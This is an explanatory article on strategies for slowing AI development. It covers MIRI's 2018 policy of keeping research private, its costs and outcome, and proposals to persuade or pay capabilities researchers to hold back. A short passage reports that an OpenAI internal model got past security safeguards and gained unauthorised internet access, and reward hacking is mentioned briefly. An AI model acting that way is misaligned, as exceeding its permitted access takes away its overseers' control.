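# Keeping AI research private or building political will for a pause: two strategies for slowing AI

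## What slowing AI capabilities means, and the two ways of attempting it

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) aim to delay the most powerful AI systems. Most come from people who think that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction, and that the technical work of preventing this needs more time than the current pace of development allows. They have broadly tried two approaches. Some keep their own research results private or try to get other researchers to hold back. Others try to build enough public and political support for governments to order a halt.

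Slowing AI rarely means slowing all of it, and software that reads X-rays, for example, is not usually a target. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace includes any action that aims at slowness in general. She also includes any demand for strong confidence that a kind of system is safe before anyone builds it, since this implies slower progress too. She notes that the wait might be permanent for some systems.

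### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance through larger models or better training methods. Safety research tries to keep such systems from doing harm. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI researchers demonstrate what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even someone who is trying. A capabilities team that reaches 99.9% on a test can publish that as a success, but a safety team is more interested in the remaining 0.1%, because a claim of safety has to rule out those cases.

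In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards, such as misuse or functions hidden inside a model. Alignment research tries to make the model itself less hazardous, for instance less prone to dishonesty or power-seeking. Systemic safety covers risks from the wider setting, such as malicious applications of AI.

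Much work is both capabilities and safety research. People prefer assistants that understand what they want, so training a model to follow its user's intentions makes it safer in one respect and more useful in nearly every other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety is distinct from capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard capability tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and computed the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Then they checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that developers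 use to test how well a model's answers suit human preferences. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench looks like another capability test.

This finding, though, covers only benchmarks and chat models from 2024. It suggests that a developer can raise its score on some "safety" tests just by building a bigger model. The argument that a particular safety technique also speeds up capabilities research is more speculative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop past human level, notes that alignment problems may hold capabilities back, since nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If that's right, solving those problems would remove a limit on capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts at safety can backfire. They propose asking whether a piece of work improves the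 balance between safety and capabilities, which is a stricter test than asking whether it has some safety benefit.

So anyone who wants to slow only capabilities research has to use judgement to sort mixed results. Companies already do this. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an experimental waiting period that the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Presumably someone at Anthropic has to decide which projects that covers.

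### Why the order of progress matters

Much of the case for treating the two kinds of research differently comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, and its mission later shifted to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

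In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the institute, proposed differential intellectual progress, which Muehlhauser's essay *The AI Problem, with Solutions* defines as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. In Muehlhauser's view, safety research was losing a race against capabilities research. One of the unsolved safety problems he described concerns an AI whose goal is defined in terms of its picture of the world. If the AI replaces that picture with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

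The argument for slowing AI capabilities assumes that there may be no second try. With most technologies, people can build something, watch it fail and repair it, so safety can lag a little behind capabilities. If a badly built superhuman system could prevent anyone from correcting it, safety would have to come first. Someone who rejects this assumption has much less reason to care which advances first, and less reason to slow anything down.

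*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The *capability frontier* is how powerful the best existing systems are, and the *safety range* is how powerful a system people can handle safely. AI research in general pushes the frontier outward, safety research extends the range, and the danger comes when the frontier exceeds the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system is twelve years away and the means of controlling it are fifteen years away. If the system is delayed by four years, the means of control arrive first. If it is delayed by two, there is still a gap of one year, which is better than three but may still be fatal. Delaying both by four years leaves the order unchanged.

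That last case matters because the two dates are not independent. Safety researchers increasingly use AI systems in their work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for half as long before the next replaces it, so less safety work gets done at each level of capability. Restraint would lengthen that time. But some safety work requires studying more capable systems, so delaying capabilities would also delay that work.

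In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Such help could also speed up safety research, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cautions that safety may be harder to accelerate, because progress on it is harder to measure, and that human institutions may not speed up at all.

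It also matters who slows down. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik considers a world where the people chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else stops to think. The careful people are then less likely to win the race, and the outcome could be worse than with no slowdown. He does not treat this as decisive. In his example, where the United States slows its technology and China does not, he guesses that the harm from China's gain would be very small compared with the harm that faster technology could do to the whole planet.

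### Two ways of producing delay

*Direct restriction* means slowing AI by acting on research itself. Its simplest form is *withholding*, in which researchers don't publish a result because it could speed up capabilities research. MIRI adopted a policy like this in 2018. Direct restriction also includes persuading other researchers to hold back, and the *buyout*, which means paying capabilities researchers to stop, change field or keep their results private. As far as the public record shows, buyouts have only been proposed.

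*Political will* is the willingness of voters, officials and governments to adopt and enforce a measure despite its drawbacks. Here the measure is a *pause*, an enforced halt or cap on developing more powerful AI systems, for a set time or until a condition is met. Building political will is meant to make a later decision to pause possible, and does not delay AI development by itself.

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that would let a company build a much stronger model. Under direct restriction, she keeps the method private, and the company goes without it until somebody else finds it, perhaps eight months later. Under the political strategy, she may well publish it. The company plans a training run using the method, but by then enough voters and legislators worry about such systems that a new law forbids the run until the company meets some safety condition. Withholding the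 method delays the company even if nobody in government has heard of AI risk. The law binds every company within its reach, including those that already have the method, but the campaign for it causes no delay if the vote fails.

Those eight months are an example of *counterfactual delay*, meaning how much later a development arrives because of an action than it would have without it. This delay can't be observed directly, because the course of events without the action never took place, and the visible length of an interruption can mislead. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this very substantial in a race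 where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

The closeness of the race also limits what the delay achieves. If a rival three weeks behind Anthropic keeps working, the world gets a model of that strength three weeks late instead of six, and if the rival is level, the world gets it on time. Anthropic has also continued smaller-scale internal research, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that this will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. But if rivals took the announcement as a reason to slow down themselves, the world would get the model more than six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

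### From open research to a few large companies

In the 2000s AI researchers mostly published what they found, so anyone could build on it. Very few people feared where this might lead. They had the Singularity Institute, from 2005 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, some blogs, and a handful of donors, most importantly the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Muehlhauser's advice in 2012 was correspondingly modest. He suggested donating to organisations that did safety research and persuading people to take the subject seriously, "especially AI researchers" and people in positions of influence. Both audiences matter to the later strategies, but his list did not include asking researchers to stop publishing or governments to step in.

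The field then became more technical and more respectable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's origins to philosophical arguments by Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning these into a research agenda. One of the five problems the 2016 paper described was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

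Funding grew much faster on the companies' side. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and gave OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, $30 million. WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut in November 2026, about 2,700 times OpenAI's grant. A few such companies now lead the field. They are usually called *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time.

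Frontier developers have begun to restrain themselves slightly. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to UA.News, Anthropic has used a delay of its own to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic's staff move is a fairly literal example of differential intellectual progress within one company.

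None of this makes the companies supporters of a pause. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in the same essay he asks for limits that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. A legal cap that holds until a condition is met is hard to tell apart from a conditional pause. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay was a sequel to one in which Amodei had called for a slowdown that September. The earlier essay was part of a round of commitments by company leaders, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin doubted at the time that companies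 with competing incentives would slow down.

The main dates are these:

- 2000: founding of the Singularity Institute
- 2012: Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of differential intellectual progress
- 2013: the institute's change of name to MIRI
- 2018: MIRI's "nondisclosed by default" policy
- Late 2022: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT
- 2023: the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause; the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park
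- September 2026: Amodei's first essay on slowing AI; OpenAI's pause in training
- November 30, 2026: announcement of Anthropic's training delay; Amodei's second essay

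## The case for keeping one's own AI research private

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute. The institute was then spending about $500,000 a year. Karnofsky agreed with the institute that an "unfriendly" AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that a friendly one would do enormous good if it came first. But he doubted that the institute had the right team to build a friendly AI, because the team had few achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy.

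The staff said they were already trying to publish in academic journals but were less sure about patents and products. Their mission was to get friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and making public any knowledge that helps people build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) could "work directly against our mission". Karnofsky replied that a team with real insight into general intelligence should be able to produce innovations in harmless areas along the way, such as speech recognition and translation software. He argued that these would bring in money and prestige and give the team a check on its own intuitions. The staff disagreed but said they might change their minds.

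Translation turned out to be a poor example of a harmless area. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper about machine translation. Nobody could have known this in 2011, which lends some support to the institute's worry. But Karnofsky also had a point about accountability, since outsiders can't check whether a team is any good if it publishes nothing.

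Some of the institute's followers said much the same in 2012, when they discussed online whether it should run a secret AI project. Several thought that secrecy would ruin its credibility and perhaps its funding. One wrote a mock conversation in which a donor asks how the work is going, hears that it is all secret, and backs away. Another pointed out that an organisation with no results has an incentive to claim that it has some but they are too dangerous to publish.

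### MIRI's policy of 2018

The institute had occasionally withheld results since at least 2010. In November 2018 Nate Soares (2018), executive director of what was by then called MIRI, announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

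The research that MIRI was most excited about had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems are built using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting systems work, but no one knows quite how. MIRI was looking for an alternative foundation that would be transparent and controllable from the start. Soares called this kind of work "deconfusion", meaning developing concepts clear enough that people can discuss, for instance, what an AI is aiming at without talking nonsense. He did not expect the new methods to be able to recognize pictures of cats any time soon.

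Soares named no committee to decide on releases and set no formal test beyond the expected benefit. He described closed research rooms at MIRI where everyone understood that ideas would leave, if ever, only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. In practice, MIRI allowed more leeway. One researcher who arrived from an internship at OpenAI agreed with MIRI that his work would be public by default. MIRI could also share a result with a few chosen groups, such as another closed safety team, without publishing it. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists several public write-ups, including a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers, but describes the public work as unrepresentative of the whole.

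Only one of the several reasons Soares gave for the policy is directly about capabilities. It's hard to predict what a deep insight will lead to, which he illustrated with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety idea of this sort would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's concepts turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might open new routes to more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later. MIRI couldn't tell which sort it had, so Soares favoured waiting to publish, possibly for a very long time. He conceded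 that this matters less if AGI is close, because capabilities researchers would then have little time to build on MIRI's ideas.

The most unusual reason for secrecy is that it lets researchers think more freely. Soares wanted them "to not have walls within their own heads". He and many of his colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. Alignment and capabilities are so closely related that this excluded a large part of the search, quite possibly including the insights they most needed. Under the new policy, researchers could explore an idea and share it with colleagues before anyone considered whether to publish it. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely in closed retreats and research rooms.

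That evidence is thin, because it consists of researchers' own reports and retreats may help for other reasons. In 2020 MIRI itself said that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and limited length.

The other reasons are mostly about time. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders is slow, and Soares found that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it cared about them. Machine learning researchers also weren't using MIRI's published theories. Soares compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations.

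If nobody uses the ideas, keeping them private doesn't slow anyone down, which fits a little awkwardly with the worry about capabilities. Soares's position makes sense if the ideas become powerful only once someone has distilled them, as he expected. But then any slowing of capabilities was years away and depended on MIRI's research succeeding.

Soares acknowledged that keeping research private would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess new researchers and to convince donors, and that MIRI would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. MIRI would also no longer speed up the work of other safety researchers, though this worried him less. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less scarce, and MIRI no longer thought that outreach was what it did best. On balance, Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

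### How much to keep private

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, at a time when AI researchers routinely posted papers online before peer review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. He welcomed it as an experiment but didn't go as far as recommending that others copy it. The experiment is also hard for others to learn from, because an organisation that publishes little gives them little data. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on this.

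Some people in the field have since gone further than MIRI, arguing that alignment researchers should share nearly all their ideas about AI only in private, with colleagues they trust. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have far more money, so an idea that could help both will probably help capabilities more. The advocates of privacy think it makes little difference if the idea is already public, because writing about it still draws the attention of people who had overlooked it. They also don't accept a small effect as an excuse for publishing, since the overall danger is the sum of many small effects. No private network for sharing such work existed when they made this proposal, so they advised researchers without trusted colleagues to keep quiet or think about something else.

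Whether this is sensible depends largely on how much a stray idea is worth to a capabilities team. Critics of the strict rule think it is worth very little. Capabilities researchers have more ideas than they can test, and the history of the field is full of clever proposals that didn't work. What they lack is knowledge of which ideas are correct. On this view, an essay by a safety researcher about how minds might work gives a company almost nothing. A new training trick gives it a good deal if it comes with experiments showing that it works, and at least one of the critics would think twice about publishing that. The critics also worry that people who are afraid to say something about capabilities will soon be afraid to think about it, and so understand the technology less well than they need to. (Soares had the same fear, but concluded that researchers need more privacy.)

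The critics are probably right about most ideas in the short run, but their test would miss the kind of case that worried Soares, in which a concept with no immediate use changes how later researchers think.

A less sweeping approach is to weigh each result separately. Suppose a safety researcher has an idea about how general intelligence might work. If the idea is wrong, keeping it private does little harm. If it is right, anyone who builds AGI will have to discover it, so somebody else will eventually publish it. The researcher can therefore keep it private, work out what it means for safety, and discuss it freely once it is common knowledge. She may lose the credit, and other safety researchers will start on it later. Researchers who make these decisions rarely find out whether they were right, and at least one who works this way finds it stressful.

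Conjecture, an AI safety organisation, published its internal policy on *infohazards* (information that can do harm by spreading), partly so that others could hold it to account. It also hoped that organisations with similar policies could work together with more confidence, since people can talk more freely when both sides know what they may pass on. This addresses the loss of outside collaborators, one of the losses Soares had listed, at least where both sides adopt such rules.

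### What secrecy costs

MIRI published very little in 2018, so donors had almost no output to compare with that of other safety organisations. They couldn't tell whether the team had important results, had no results, or just enjoyed feeling it had secrets. Donors who give on trust may be rewarding charlatans, but if they refuse, they push honest researchers to publish dangerous work to raise money. A few large donors might solve this by reading the private work and vouching for it to everyone else.

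MIRI's defenders answered that outsiders had hardly scrutinised its work when it was open. One sympathetic observer recalled that MIRI had prepared formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a new field sprang up around them, and that almost nobody read them or built on them. This reply is fair but incomplete. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a substantial donation because it liked a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The sympathetic observer confirmed this and added that the foundation had thought MIRI's work was pretty terrible before that paper. If these recollections are right, one good public result changed the mind of MIRI's most important funder.

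MIRI lost less in donations than one might have feared. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. But more than two thirds of this money came from Open Philanthropy, and a secretive group without such a patron would probably have found it much harder to raise money.

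Recruits faced the same problem as donors. Buck Shlegeris, who did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs, warned readers in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he couldn't answer many questions about his own research because it wasn't public. Presumably some of the engineers he interviewed had to decide whether to join without knowing much about the work they would do.

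Mistakes are also harder to catch in private. A Cold War argument, originally about military technology, holds that secrecy changes how a team settles disputes. In open science, an outsider with nothing to lose can point out that the director's favourite idea is wrong, but inside a secret project, influence tends to decide the same disagreement. Secret projects may do well for a few years on habits their members formed in open research, then decline.

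People who doubt that such decline is inevitable point to the United States' National Security Agency, which has worked in secret for decades and probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. But the agency is enormous, and its codebreakers can see whether an attack works. MIRI was small, and Soares admitted that its progress had to be judged mainly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A team in that position needs outside critics much more than the NSA does.

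Even insiders may find it hard to work out whether feedback is worth the risk. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a small team Kwa worked on from September 2022 to September 2023. The team worried about a scenario in which it had a low chance of a big success, while sharing its ideas carried a fixed 15% chance of a big boost to capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the boost would do a fifth as much harm as success would do good. The expected harm from sharing would then equal that of losing a 3% chance of success (a fifth of 15%). The project would still be worthwhile if the team's chance of success were 10%, but would do more harm than good if it were 1%. A participant remarked that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for such research. The same participant wanted less privacy as the project went on, since by then the team had concrete directions that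 outsiders could comment on.

Secrecy can also isolate colleagues from one another. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* recommends a central organisation for the best researchers that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and argues that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect. One former MIRI researcher recalls being told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. A reply from MIRI's side accepted the account as an honest report of what the researcher remembered.

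Defenders compare such rules to the "need to know" principle in armies and intelligence services, which limits how much any single leak can expose. They add that it may be too late to set up rules once somebody has found a dangerous secret. Both points are reasonable in general, but they do little to justify this rule, which concealed only who was on a secret project. Staff could have told each other "I'm working on something I can't discuss" without revealing anything technical. The rule also hindered free discussion among colleagues, which Soares counted among the main benefits of keeping research private.

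### What became of the research

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the programme it had begun in 2017, but also disappointment at the concrete results so far. A year later, in MIRI's next strategy update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

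This announcement counts against the suspicion that MIRI used secrecy to hide failure, since MIRI admitted the failure publicly and without much prompting. Before then, though, outsiders had no good way to check the earlier report of steady progress. They also can't learn much from the outcome, because Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Someone who read the full work might have been able to tell. Another group with the same idea could now spend three years repeating the work.

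It is less clear that the policy contributed to the failure. Soares had expected it to speed up the research, but two years later MIRI found the research too slow, so the policy was at least a disappointment. However, most attempts to replace a field's foundations fail whether or not anyone publishes them, and MIRI did not blame secrecy. During the pandemic, many of the researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside, where, according to MIRI's update, they got feedback faster and changed direction more often. The biggest of these changes was giving up on the 2017 programme, so closer contact among insiders may have helped them see that it wasn't working.

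MIRI's policy of keeping research private was never much tested as a way of slowing capabilities. The danger Soares described was that successful research would produce concepts clear enough for other people to use, and MIRI's main programme didn't get that far. MIRI may have kept some ideas private that would have helped a capabilities team, but nobody outside MIRI can check.

The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) repeats the verdict on the 2017 programme and applies it to the whole field, saying that work, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what the problem requires. MIRI kept a research programme but expected to give policy and communications higher priority.

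## The case for persuading or paying other researchers to hold back

MIRI could keep only its own results private, and nearly all capabilities research went on elsewhere. Slowing that research directly means reaching researchers who work for other organizations and mostly don't share MIRI's worries. Whether this is worth trying depends on how scarce talent is. If two hundred people produce most of the important advances, persuading twenty of them to stop might slow the whole field, and a rich donor might be able to pay another twenty to do the same. If ten thousand people could do the work about equally well, losing those forty would hardly matter.

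### Early plans for persuasion

In June 2012 Muehlhauser was writing *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series of posts on what the Singularity Institute could do with donors' money. One of them, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, proposed talking to people whose work might lead to AGI and writing them introductory papers on the risks. Muehlhauser wanted to concentrate on very good researchers whose work was close to AGI, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

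The institute was also studying scientists who had given up a line of research because it might be dangerous, or who had turned to activism or ethics out of concern about their work. It hoped to learn what worries scientists enough to make them act. Michael Michaud had resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he thought trying to contact aliens might be unsafe. Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project before World War II ended. Paul Berg had joined other biologists in suspending some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms).

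These cases show that scientists sometimes make personal sacrifices to act on their fears. They give less reason to think that doing so slows research, since the Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat. Of the three, only Berg helped stop the experiments themselves, and he acted with his colleagues.

Some of Muehlhauser's readers doubted that the institute was the right messenger. One warned that careless technical arguments would make AI safety look like the concern of cranks, because experts notice such mistakes even when other people are impressed. Another suggested starting with the few researchers who already sympathised and asking them how to persuade the rest. The institute also hoped to build a friendly AI itself, so its outreach could look like an attempt to slow down competitors.

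In *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, a discussion from the same summer, one participant guessed that researchers would be much more willing to change direction than to give up AI altogether. The institute could publish guidelines recommending safer lines of work. It would need someone who understood every major area of AI well enough to judge it, and would have to decide whether to name the most dangerous areas or leave them out.

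The same participant thought grantmakers might be easier to persuade than researchers. Each grantmaker funds many researchers, is less attached to any one project, and probably thinks more about what benefits society. The idea makes sense for academic research, but another participant pointed out that private investors already paid for most work aimed at AGI. Since then, frontier developers have raised far more money from investors than any grantmaker could withhold.

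### How many people matter

*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, another discussion from 2012, was also about private investment. An AI company called Vicarious had just raised $15 million from investors including Founders Fund, the firm of Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute. The discussion began with a hypothetical in which this deal set off a wave of similar projects worth $450 million over ten years. If a third of the money went to basic capabilities research, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years at about $100,000 each. The person who proposed the scenario found it frightening and asked whether there was any way to reduce the number of capable researchers.

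Someone replied that roughly 10,000 people already worked in AI-related fields, so the whole ten-year wave would add less work than those fields did every two months. It would matter much only if a year of work at a private AGI company were around a hundred times as dangerous as a year of ordinary AI research, which seemed implausible. Others answered that most AI research at the time had little to do with AGI, so the total was the wrong comparison.

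Neither side had a good way to tell which researchers would matter, and later history doesn't clearly settle the question. A small team developed the transformer, which suggests that a few people can advance the field a long way. But they were working on translation, so a campaign aimed at self-described AGI researchers would probably have missed them.

Participants' practical suggestions included hiring the best researchers away and persuading programmers to refuse unsafe work. AI programmers were in such demand that they could easily find other jobs, so they would risk little by refusing. The person who suggested persuading programmers also wanted a confidential hotline, because management might show employees too little of a project for them to judge its safety. Somebody else raised sabotage, which other participants rejected as wrong, or as self-defeating because it would push projects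 into secrecy and turn the public against everyone who warned about AI.

By 2022 AI was advancing much faster, and some people worried about it were surprised that so few of their allies were trying to get leading researchers to stop. One of them compared the situation to Israel's efforts to prevent Iran from building nuclear weapons, though he proposed outreach for AI. Critics replied that Iran depends on a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, while plenty of researchers in neighbouring fields could retrain for AI. Defenders of the comparison thought talented people were the real bottleneck in AI too.

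The proposer also warned that a researcher who is told he is hastening the end of the world will probably tell his visitor to go away, and will be harder to reach next time, even by someone with better arguments. The proposer had tried a blunt approach with members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, and it had gone reasonably well, but many of them already believed that AI was dangerous. Staff at DeepMind or OpenAI were less likely to agree, and might need patient conversations about whether the danger was real before anyone asked them to stop.

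The effects of successful persuasion are less clear. The researchers who leave will tend to be the ones who care most about safety, and their employer, or a less careful competitor, may then build the same system without them. The proposer replied that a researcher's good intentions do little good if her daily work speeds up AGI. He also thought that a researcher who became worried but kept her job could push her company towards safety from inside. That seems right for some people, but most of the direct delay is lost if they stay. The strategy then works mainly by changing what companies do, so its success depends on how much influence the persuaded researchers have there.

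Many researchers take the danger seriously. *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, a 2023 post on David Wood's blog dw2, discusses a May and June 2022 survey of 327 people who had recently published in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In the survey, 36% agreed at least weakly that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Presumably most respondents continued their research. Someone can accept that AI might be catastrophic and still believe that her own project is harmless, or that the benefits are worth the risk, so convincing her of the danger may be only the first step in persuading her to hold back.

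### Paying for secrecy, idleness or safety work

Paying researchers to hold back might work on those whom arguments don't persuade. Proposals so far would pay them to keep their results private, to leave the field, or to work on safety instead. None of these buyouts seems to have gone ahead.

Yudkowsky came closest to a plan for secrecy in a September 2021 chat with a mostly anonymous group, which MIRI published that November. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. A result kept quiet inside a company uses up little of it. Announcing the result uses more, as does explaining the method in a paper, and releasing the code or the trained model uses more still. Unfortunately, each step also raises the researcher's prestige and often her salary.

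Yudkowsky wanted companies, and DeepMind in particular, to let researchers keep discoveries private without losing pay or promotion. He didn't expect many people to sacrifice good careers for the world, since "that is not human nature for almost all humans". He also wanted small closed teams within each company, because he thought that if 150 employees know an idea, one of them will eventually mention it to an outsider. And he thought companies should start early, because if they wait until a system is obviously close to AGI, nearly everything a competitor needs will already be public.

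This would remove a penalty for secrecy and need no outside money. A donor who tried to buy secrecy would face harder problems. She couldn't judge what a secret was worth without learning it, the researcher's employer would often own it, and regular payments would reward people for discovering more dangerous things. A company doesn't have the first two problems. But DeepMind can still use a method it keeps to itself, so this kind of secrecy mostly slows everyone else.

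Paying people to do nothing is simpler. In February 2023, a podcast host asked Yudkowsky what a listener worried about AI should do. Yudkowsky said he had no really good answers, but that with a billion dollars he might try to bribe people to leave AI development and move to the equivalent of an island. They wouldn't have to discover anything there, since the aim was "just to remove them from the system". He was improvising in a gloomy conversation, and he didn't say whom he would pay or how much.

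On dw2, Wood described the suggestion as paying researchers to lounge on a beach for more than they earned from their employers. He doubted that it would work, because many of them are motivated by what AI could do for medicine, energy and farming. A researcher who thinks she is helping to cure cancer won't necessarily stop for twice her salary, but she might if someone convinced her that her work was dangerous. A buyout may therefore still depend on persuading the researchers whose participation matters most.

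Paying for safety work avoids some of this, since the researcher gets an interesting problem along with the money. In 2022, *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposed giving each of the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million to work on alignment for three months. Anyone who found a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute would get another $100 million. Without the prize, this would cost $1 billion for 250 person-years of work, or $4 million per person-year.

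The plan's supporters expected nearly everyone to fail at alignment, so it didn't depend on good research. They hoped that a thousand clever people who had failed would then admit that the problem was hard. The researchers' three-month absence wouldn't delay AI by much. The plan would have been a very expensive form of outreach, since the money was meant to change minds.

Critics objected that nobody had a precise statement of the alignment problem, so the thousand researchers might all come back thinking they had solved it, and the judges couldn't prove them wrong without a long argument. One participant suggested letting a panel decide by majority vote and talk to the researchers throughout the three months. Another wanted to start with perhaps fifty influential people. That seems like a good idea to me, though it would appeal less to a donor in a hurry, because the trial would show whether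 anyone's opinion changed before the donor spent the other $950 million.

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed instead to hire people such as the mathematician Terence Tao, at perhaps $5 million for a year, to work on alignment on a prestigious fellowship. Since most of them weren't building AI, this would have sped up safety research without taking many people away from capabilities research. Colbourn admitted that it might even speed up capabilities research, if the newcomers had ideas useful for both.

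His one hopeful example was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who began working on alignment after readers of his blog asked what it would take and OpenAI made him a serious offer. Yudkowsky objected that people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback may do badly at alignment, where even the funders can't tell good work from bad. His objection doesn't apply to paying people to be idle, since that requires no talent for alignment. Colbourn approached people and organisations that might have run the fellowship, but none took it on. By the time he published the plan in March 2023, he thought a global moratorium on AGI development was more urgent.

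### What a buyout might achieve

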